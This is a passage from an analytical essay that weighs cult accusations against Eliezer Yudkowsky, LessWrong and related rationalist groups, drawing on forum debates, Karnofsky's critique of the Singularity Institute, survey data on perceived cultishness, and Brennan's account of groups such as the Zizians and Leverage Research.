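- **Selection of the members.** Graham said openly that an applicant's record on Hacker News counted towards admission, and he tried to keep the forum small. Stallman tried to enforce ideological purity. Yudkowsky was building a community that was meant to produce a new generation of rationalists.

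Vorobey thought Graham's superb handling of criticism made him much less of a cult leader. Stallman, in Vorobey's view, hardly ever changed his mind. Yudkowsky didn't discourage criticism, but he tended to pass over serious objections in the comments and talk with people who mostly agreed with him. Vorobey did give Yudkowsky credit for banning discussion of AI during LessWrong's first months, which he read as an attempt to stop the subject from filtering the audience.

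Vorobey's best evidence is his memory that nobody called Graham a cult leader before Hacker News, even though Graham was already famous for his essays. If people were only recoiling from strong admiration, they should have made the charge then, but it came after Graham had money to hand out and a forum to run. This isn't conclusive, because Vorobey could have misremembered and Graham's audience had grown in the meantime, but Yudkowsky's post doesn't explain the delay.

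Vorobey also objected to the habit of explaining criticism as a fashionable stand against a supposed cult leader, which he called dangerous "even when true". Someone accused of leading a cult can explain any disagreement by saying that the critic is being contrary to prove they are free. He advised Yudkowsky to give up that explanation, or at least to demand strict evidence before using it. Yudkowsky replied that "you can't actually refuse to employ explanations". He could decline to talk about one, but he couldn't choose which was true. Vorobey answered that people can rarely be certain which explanation of someone's behaviour is true, so it makes sense to be more sceptical of the one that flatters you.

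Vorobey made the stronger argument. A leader who dismisses a sound objection as showing off may never find out that he was wrong, which is worse than losing a little time by taking a show-off seriously.

### How much the label is worth as evidence

In a shorter comment, a reader argued that only a few groups get called cultish, so the label is probably very informative. The reader thought it unwise to find one labelled group that seems fine and then ignore the label. The straightforward approach, in the reader's view, would be to collect data on many groups, including how often people call each of them cultish, and see which characteristics go with the label.

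Graham's case can make the label weaker evidence that a group is a cult. But the label would count in a group's favour only if people applied it to harmless groups more often than to cultish ones, and his case gives no reason to think they do.

One case shouldn't weaken the evidence much either. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that 5% of groups are cultish, and that people call 80% of those cults but only two out of ten harmless groups. Hearing the label should raise your estimate from 5% to about 17%. Adding Graham makes it three out of eleven harmless groups, which lowers the estimate to 13%. Adding Spolsky, whom nobody accused, makes it three out of twelve and raises the estimate to 14%. Yudkowsky came across Graham because people were accusing him, and didn't look for popular essayists whom nobody accused.

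The same arithmetic applies to one commenter's complaint that the charge is a "pure double bind", because admitting it confirms it and denying it makes it look worth denying. Gwern, another commenter, replied that an accusation is weak evidence and that a good defence can lower people's estimates of how likely the charge is to be true. Those estimates may not return to their original level, but the accused is still better off for answering.

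Kottke quoted a friendly remark in *Inc.* that likened Y Combinator to a cult. The remark partly helps Yudkowsky, since it shows how easily people apply the word to a harmless organisation. But it counts more against his explanation, because the speaker had a reason for the comparison and was not recoiling from admiration.

Some details in the cover story, Max Chafkin's *The Start-up Guru* (2009), fit Vorobey's list. Graham chose eight startups from 227 applications in the first year. Founders got a grey T-shirt with the motto "Make something people want", and those who sold their company got a black one with the motto in the past tense. The story also reports that Graham's original advertisement promised founders they could work when and where they liked. This counts against the accusations Yudkowsky had quoted about long hours and separation from family, though an advertisement is weak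 evidence of how anyone lived.

People have continued to associate the word with Graham. Karpf, in *Paul Graham and the Cult of the Founder*, calls Y Combinator "chiefly, the Cult of the Founder" and complains that its companies' leaders are too convinced of their own moral superiority. He is criticizing an ideology, not alleging that anyone was deprived of sleep.

### What members see in groups they call cults

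Researchers had collected data on cults before 2009. According to Psychiatric Times, Chambers and colleagues studied 308 former members of 101 groups to build a scale of psychological abuse. But because the sample included only former members, it can't show how people who stayed saw the same groups.

In December 2025, Clearer Thinking, which makes free online tools for reasoning, came closer to what the commenter wanted. Travis M.'s *What makes something a cult?* reports data from 1,528 people who had used its cult assessment tool. Users pick a group and rate it from 0 to 4 on each of fifteen traits, such as withholding information from new members, expecting large donations or discouraging close ties with outsiders. They then rate how much of a cult it is, from 0 to 100%. Travis M. calls this last rating perceived cultishness. He analysed it only for people rating a group they belonged to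 or had left, and does not report how many of the 1,528 did so.

Discouraging people from seeking outside information had the strongest correlation with perceived cultishness. The weakest correlations were for making unusual predictions about the future (*r* = 0.36) and having unusual practices (*r* = 0.41). Unusual predictions alone account for about 13% of the variation in perceived cultishness, which is the square of their correlation. Twelve of the fifteen correlations were large by the usual standards of social science.

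He also ran a regression, which estimates what each trait adds once the others are known. Pressure to conform was the strongest predictor, and a rise of one standard deviation in that rating went with a rise of 0.14 standard deviations in perceived cultishness. The figure is small partly because the traits are correlated with one another. Unusual predictions no longer made a statistically significant difference, and neither did demands on members' time. Together the ratings accounted for 63% of the variation in perceived cultishness (*R*² = 0.63).

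These results count against the idea that "cult" mostly means "weird". Yudkowsky had leaned towards that idea in 2007, when he noticed that people asked him the cult question more often about AI than about probability theory. The people in this sample seem to have cared much more about control than about weirdness. Y Combinator would probably do well by their standards, since Graham mainly advises founders in Chafkin's article to listen to their users and change a bad idea, which means getting information from outside the group.

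The 63% probably overstates how well the traits explain the judgment. Each person supplied both the trait ratings and the verdict, so someone who left a group in anger may have rated it badly on every trait, a reverse halo effect. Travis M. acknowledges that the verdict may have influenced the ratings. The order of the questions matters too, because users gave their verdict just after fifteen questions about what cults do. When researchers recruited LessWrong readers for a similar questionnaire, one of them realised halfway through that the questions implied a different definition from his own, started again, and cut his rating of his group from 25% to 4%.

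The sample was also self-selected, and it rated groups from the inside, whereas Yudkowsky's accusers were mostly readers and outsiders. Members get used to their group's predictions and may no longer find them odd. They also know whether anyone would mind if they read a hostile article. An outsider sees the odd predictions first and has to guess at the rest. Under Yudkowsky's post, a commenter called kurige pointed to a picture that seemed to show Yudkowsky in monk's robes, his stories of quasi-Masonic rituals and his talk of a "Bayesian conspiracy". Kurige enjoyed all this as a joke but told him that if he was trying not to look like a cult, he was "doing it wrong". These things are all odd, but none of them involves controlling anyone. So weirdness could matter little to members and still explain much of what outsiders say. Asking outsiders to rate the same groups would test this.

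Yudkowsky's own explanation remains untested, because none of the fifteen traits measures how much members admire their leader. The closest trait is that the group or its leader claims to have important knowledge that nobody else has, but a group can admire someone enormously without believing that.

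## The charge after the post, 2010 to 2026

Yudkowsky's post was about people who feel uneasy praising somebody else, but the next serious complaint on LessWrong was about how highly he rated himself. In August 2010, a graduate student in pure mathematics posted *Existential Risk and Public Relations*, which argued that Yudkowsky was putting people off his cause of reducing risks that could wipe out humanity.

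The student's main example was Yudkowsky's answer when asked what would happen if a meteorite hit him. He had said that his colleague Michael Vassar would take over responsibility for "seeing the planet through to safety", and that a second colleague would have the job of recognising "another Eliezer Yudkowsky if one showed up". The student thought that people who find such a claim incredible think less of the speaker and then of whatever the speaker supports, even if the claim is true, because they can't check it. The student concluded that giving money to the Singularity Institute might do net harm, and advised donors to wait until the institute made its staff more careful.

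The evidence for this was thin. The student had met many clever people who had heard of Yudkowsky and didn't believe him, but some of them might never have cared about human extinction. Carl Shulman thought the institute had done the cause more good than harm. Vassar's reply is more troubling, if the student understood it correctly. Vassar seemed to think that anyone put off by such remarks was too irrational to be worth recruiting, and an organisation that believes this can keep losing supporters without concluding that it has made a mistake.

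The student went further on 19 August, in *The Importance of Self-Doubt* (2010). Most of the student's acquaintances outside LessWrong who had heard of Yudkowsky thought that he had delusions of grandeur and that the forum looked "suspiciously like the cult of Objectivism". The student thought Yudkowsky and his readers were considerably more rational than Ayn Rand and hers, but still saw "unsettling parallels".

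The student had experienced the problem in high school, when they believed God had planned for them to save the human race. The student argued that people fit new evidence into stories that flatter them, so they should learn to take pride in doubting themselves. That pride would give them some consolation when they got bad news about their abilities. Yudkowsky had recommended the opposite: "Take no pride in your confession that you too are biased". He thought people who enjoy admitting their flaws lose the urge to fix them.

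A reader had said that Yudkowsky believed he was the most important person in history, and Yudkowsky had replied without denying it. The student took this as confirmation, then had to add a note after someone pointed to an essay in which Yudkowsky openly doubted his own abilities.

One commenter answered that a high opinion of one's work need not be a delusion. If unsafe AI threatens everyone and safe AI is possible, then even a small contribution to building safe AI matters more than most people's work. In a world of seven billion people, cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million saves 7,000 lives in expectation. The only step in this argument that is about Yudkowsky is the claim that his work contributes at all. The commenter thought Yudkowsky was overconfident about that, but less so than the student supposed.

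This is a good reply to the charge of vanity, but it only supports "more important than most people", which is a much weaker claim than "most important in history". A stranger would also have to accept several unusual claims about AI before the speaker stopped sounding grandiose.

The student later regretted how the posts had come across. In *Reflections on a Personal Public Relations Failure* (2010), they admitted the irony of having lectured the institute on public relations and then damaged their own credibility. In notes added to the earlier posts in 2014, they wrote that their picture of the institute had been somewhat unrepresentative and that the criticisms no longer applied.

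### Two checklists and an argument about pay

Some commenters on *Existential Risk and Public Relations* were more worried than the student. Roko, a regular contributor, had just left the forum after what one commenter considered abuse. That commenter thought a stranger who knew only about this episode would reasonably suspect "some loony cult thing". Another replied that LessWrong doesn't function like a cult, because critics "start coming out of the woodwork" as soon as one person speaks up.

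Then they checked LessWrong against published lists of cult traits, an exercise Yudkowsky had called futile in 2007. One reader used two lists, by the sociologist Eileen Barker and the writer Shirley Harrison, and concluded from both that LessWrong was likely a cult. Another used the same lists and concluded that it probably wasn't. They disagreed, for example, about whether the forum's contempt for religion meant it divided the world into "us" and "them". The second reader pointed out that LessWrong greatly respected the work of Robert Aumann, who is religious.

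They made progress only when they argued about a single trait. Harrison's list includes leaders who enrich themselves, and the defender offered to give $50 to charity if Yudkowsky's salary was far above the average for researchers at comparable nonprofits. Someone looked up the institute's tax filing and found that it had paid him $88,610 in 2008. The median income where he lived was $69,000. Comparing his pay with local incomes doesn't settle a bet about researchers' salaries, but it suggests that he wasn't getting rich.

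### What newcomers saw

In 2012 another member noticed that Google was completing "less wrong c" with "cult". The member's post, *Cult impressions of Less Wrong/Singularity Institute*, proposed changes to the pages that newcomers read first. One page said that some people considered the Sequences the most important work they had ever read. Another said that little else on the site would make sense to anyone who skipped certain essays. The member thought this second claim was obviously false.

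Yudkowsky's post bears on this complaint, which was about praise. He would presumably have defended a reader who thought the Sequences were the most important thing they had ever read, just as he defended his own love of *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. But the site was quoting praise of its founder's essays to strangers, which is closer to advertising. One commenter, Grognor, was sick of the subject and blamed Yudkowsky's essays about cults for planting the idea, arguing that people see the two words together and assume a connection.

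A commenter called cousin_it worried instead that more and more readers seemed to think they had a duty to sacrifice their lives to help build safe AI. Yudkowsky, cousin_it thought, should "run screaming in the other direction" from the first such person he saw. In cousin_it's view, teachers of rationality should help students achieve the goals they already have. If LessWrong converted people to its founder's cause without making them more successful in ordinary life, it was probably teaching something other than rationality.

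Vladimir Nesov answered that people often act on urges they have never examined, so correcting their reasoning may change their goals without anyone steering them. That is true, but it doesn't explain why so many of them end up with the same goal. Wei Dai described a more ordinary cause. He once spent about a week at the institute's house and found his values shifting simply because he was among more altruistic people. Most of the effect wore off after he left.

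Some people made sacrifices, including one commenter who had given up "some very important relationships" to move to California. Others doubted that such sacrifices were common, and suspected that Yudkowsky and his colleagues mostly did work they would have enjoyed anyway. None of them mentioned anyone forcing a member to do anything. But cousin_it's proposed test, whether members do better at ordinary things, is fair for any group that claims to teach better thinking.

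### Karnofsky's verdict on the institute

Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, applied much the same test that year. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), he explained why GiveWell would not recommend the institute to donors.

Much of his case concerned AI. He put the chance of disaster at over 90% even if the institute built an AI that it and a hundred expert checkers believed to be safe. He reasoned that complicated plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way. He also thought the institute had neglected a safer option, software that recommends actions and leaves people to carry them out, as Google Maps does with routes.

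The rest concerned the organisation, which had few impressive endorsements and published little. In 2009 it had lost $118,803 to theft, or 22% of that year's budget. Karnofsky also saw no good evidence for its apparent belief that its people were unusually rational. He had read most of the Sequences, enjoyed them and disagreed with very little, but he compared them to a series of sensible essays about basketball, which wouldn't show that the writer could play. A successful business or a prestigious award would have impressed him more, but the institute seemed to him to have passed up chances to test itself in such ways.

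Karnofsky suspected that some fans credited Yudkowsky with superior rationality just because his essays seemed clever. This is the halo effect, which Yudkowsky had warned against. The 2009 post does not answer this criticism, because Karnofsky had no trouble praising the essays and objected to what people inferred from them.

He also thought the institute tended to blame disagreement on other people's inferior rationality when it should have been sharpening its arguments. That is close to the view the student had attributed to Vassar two years earlier. Vorobey had warned of a similar risk in Yudkowsky's explanation of the cult charge.

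The institute took Karnofsky's criticism well. Its executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, read a draft of the post and said he generally agreed that the complaints were either correct or ones the institute had not yet answered clearly. LessWrong's readers voted the post up heavily, which a group that could not bear criticism would be unlikely to do.

### Loosemore and the ban from SL4

Richard Loosemore, who taught mathematics and physics at Wells College in New York and did research on AI, thought Karnofsky had been too kind. In the comments he called the institute "a cult-like community in which dissent is ruthlessly suppressed". He was still angry about a 2006 argument on SL4 that had ended with Yudkowsky banning him.

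The argument was about a famous psychology experiment in which researchers describe a woman called Linda and ask whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Many people choose the second, although it can't be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Loosemore suggested that people hear the first option as "a bank teller and not a feminist", in which case their answer may be reasonable.

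Yudkowsky called this an "old, old, old alternative hypothesis" that experimenters had refuted many times. Loosemore protested that he had not made that claim, and named several psychologists he had talked to or whose work he had studied. Yudkowsky replied on 25 August 2006 that he had looked up two of them and found no papers in what he considered the relevant field. He concluded that Loosemore did not know the field existed, and ended by telling Loosemore to "RTFM", programmers' rude shorthand for "read the manual".

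Loosemore says the ban came shortly after he offered to let an outside expert settle the matter. One person who had been on the list thought Yudkowsky was basically right about the science but that the ban was disproportionate. Another recalled that Loosemore disagreed often and not very diplomatically, but said he was obviously not a troll and that Yudkowsky had treated him as one. This person also recalled that the list went quiet for months afterwards, probably because people were disgusted.

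Yudkowsky should not have banned someone he was in the middle of arguing with. The ban had nothing to do with anyone's fear of praising him, and it came uncomfortably close to casting out dissenters, which he had described in his own essays as a mark of cultishness.

Loosemore had less evidence that the suppression continued. He complained that LessWrong had thrown his comments "to the trash". Muehlhauser replied that readers had voted them down, which hid them behind a button anyone could click, and that this happened to regular members too. He added that he and Yudkowsky had deep disagreements, but Yudkowsky had still suggested him for executive director. When someone asked why readers had voted up Karnofsky's criticism, Loosemore said the institute wanted Karnofsky's money. But many of the voters had no connection with the institute, and some of the forum's regulars did not support donating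 to it.

### The small groups

The later accusations are much more serious, and most of them aren't about Yudkowsky or his institute. In *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (2025), Ozy Brennan counted perhaps half a dozen small groups with very strange beliefs that had formed within the rationalist community. Some had apparently done no harm. Brennan had unusual access to the groups but little distance from them, being a rationalist and having interviewed ten people associated with various groups, some of them exes or friends of friends.

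The best known are the Zizians, a loose group of vegan anarchists named after a blogger called Ziz. As of August 2025, people had linked them to six violent deaths, including the alleged killing of Curtis Lind, the main witness in the case against several of them. Brennan relates other violence as fact, including a sword attack on the group's landlord and a shootout with police, but reports no verdicts. The group has no former members to interview, and Brennan admits that any account of its inner life is speculative.

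Black Lotus was a camp at the Burning Man festival led by Brent Dill, whom Brennan describes as an alleged rapist. Dill taught his followers that people are selfish and constantly deceive one another. One follower considered this teaching worse than the sexual boundary violations or the pressure to take drugs, because it took so long afterwards to trust anybody.

Leverage Research, a private research organisation, seems to have gone wrong without anyone acting maliciously. Its staff developed a theory of how beliefs and goals fit together in the mind, and used it on one another in "debugging" sessions that could last six hours or more. They came to believe that mental processes could pass from one person to another through tiny facial expressions and other unconscious signals. They called these processes "demons", at first as a metaphor. Later many of them took the occult seriously enough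 that colleagues had to allow for it when deciding who would fetch the groceries. Eventually factions used occult rituals against one another. But conditions varied widely between research groups, and some stayed basically normal throughout.

Several of Brennan's interviewees thought the Sequences supplied the raw material for a cult. The essays seem to promise readers an art of thinking that will solve their problems and give them a part in saving the world. This appeals most to people with serious problems, some of whom look for an authority to fulfil the promise. But Brennan finds that Yudkowsky "shows little interest in running" a cult. He keeps his distance from community organisations, surrounds himself with people who disagree with him and discourages isolation.

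This is better evidence for Yudkowsky than anything in his 2009 post, because it concerns what he does rather than why people accuse him. It doesn't clear the Sequences, though, because other people can use a writer's ideas to build a cult even if he doesn't want followers.

Admiration did play a part in Black Lotus. Dill convinced some people that he was an extraordinary genius who would achieve fantastic things once he got over his depression, so they thought they should spend whatever time and money it took to cure him. Learning from Yudkowsky to admire without embarrassment would not have particularly protected someone against this. They would have needed to ask what Dill had actually achieved, as Karnofsky did about the institute.

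### Why some groups went wrong

Brennan's interviewees mostly blamed beliefs, and insisted that they had acted on what they thought was true. Many academics who study abusive groups instead treat the beliefs as excuses and think the real control comes from threats, exhaustion and isolation. Rationalists admire "taking ideas seriously", which means working out the consequences of a belief and acting on them. According to Brennan, the Zizians held an obscure version of decision theory under which you should always escalate when threatened, and had argued for it coherently for years before any violence.

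Brennan also asked about daily life and found that members of troubled groups talked endlessly about psychology and one another, including in tense ten-hour conversations about what it meant to eat the last chip. In Benton House, an early rationalist group house that turned out well, people learned to drive and got programming jobs. One resident, Mike Blume, had arrived depressed and unemployed, and believed that the future of the universe depended on his getting out of bed. He now works as a programmer and gives to charity. At Leverage, too, the teams with practical goals, such as launching a cryptocurrency, tended to do better. This supports Karnofsky's point about testing yourself against the world, though healthier people may also find it easier to take on practical work.

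Isolation made matters worse. Leverage's researchers lived together, usually dated one another and relied on the organisation for meals and even their mail. Dill isolated people more crudely. When a follower objected to something he had done, Dill consulted several others. If three agreed with the objector and one agreed with Dill, he sent only that one to talk to the objector, who never heard from the other three. In Asch's experiments, a single ally was enough to free most people from the majority's pressure.

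Oliver Habryka, who leads the team that runs LessWrong, put more weight on the wish to fit in. He was writing in 2023, after the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been a major donor to causes many rationalists support. In his account, a fairly normal group forms around a demanding standard, such as doing as much good as possible, and members gain respect by showing how well they meet it. Insecure members compete to show more devotion. Those who dislike this leave, which raises the average devotion among those who stay and makes the next round of competition more extreme.

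The departures alone can raise a group's average devotion a lot. Imagine ten people whose devotion runs from 1 to 10, and suppose anyone more than three points below the average leaves. The average starts at 5.5, so the people at 1 and 2 leave. It rises to 6.5, and the person at 3 leaves. It then settles at 7, although nobody has become more devoted. The competition pushes the average up further.

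Habryka gave his theory no more than an even chance of explaining these cases. It fits a group whose members live and work together better than it fits the man accused of killing Lind, who seems to have had little contact with Ziz beyond reading her blog. If the accusation is true, his case suggests that beliefs alone can sometimes be enough. At Leverage, it is much harder to separate the effect of beliefs from that of group life, because the people who held the strange beliefs also lived together.

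### The members' defence

Others still apply the word "cult" to the whole community. In a New York Times article about the rationalists, the journalist Cade Metz quoted a chaplain, Greg Epstein, who argued that they and the effective altruists, a closely related movement that tries to do as much good as possible, are a cult. One member responded by going through the first list of ten warning signs that Google offered. The member argued that the community has no leader whom members must obey, that it awards prizes for criticism of its own ideas, and that people who leave often keep their friends. The member conceded one sign, that followers never feel "good enough", because many members feel guilty for not being rational or altruistic enough.

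A commenter replied that a devout Mormon could answer the same list just as comfortably, and wrote out the answers. Members of any group tend to find that the warning signs don't apply to them. Still, an outsider can easily check some of the rationalist's answers, such as the one about prizes for criticism.

The defence is most convincing about the community as a whole, which has thousands of members and nobody in charge, and much less convincing about a dozen people in a shared house. Leverage's researchers could become isolated even if the wider community didn't try to cut anyone off. Other rationalists sometimes made this worse, because Leverage's staff had to justify or apologise for the group at parties and so went to fewer of them.

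The member also asked whether abuse is more common among rationalists than in other communities, and was confident that it isn't. One of Brennan's interviewees similarly suspected that rationalists are only "more interestingly dysfunctional" than other people, since a murder with a philosophical motive gets more attention than an ordinary one. Finding out would require counting the harmful groups among rationalists and among comparable communities of young people living far from home, which neither the member nor Brennan tried to do.
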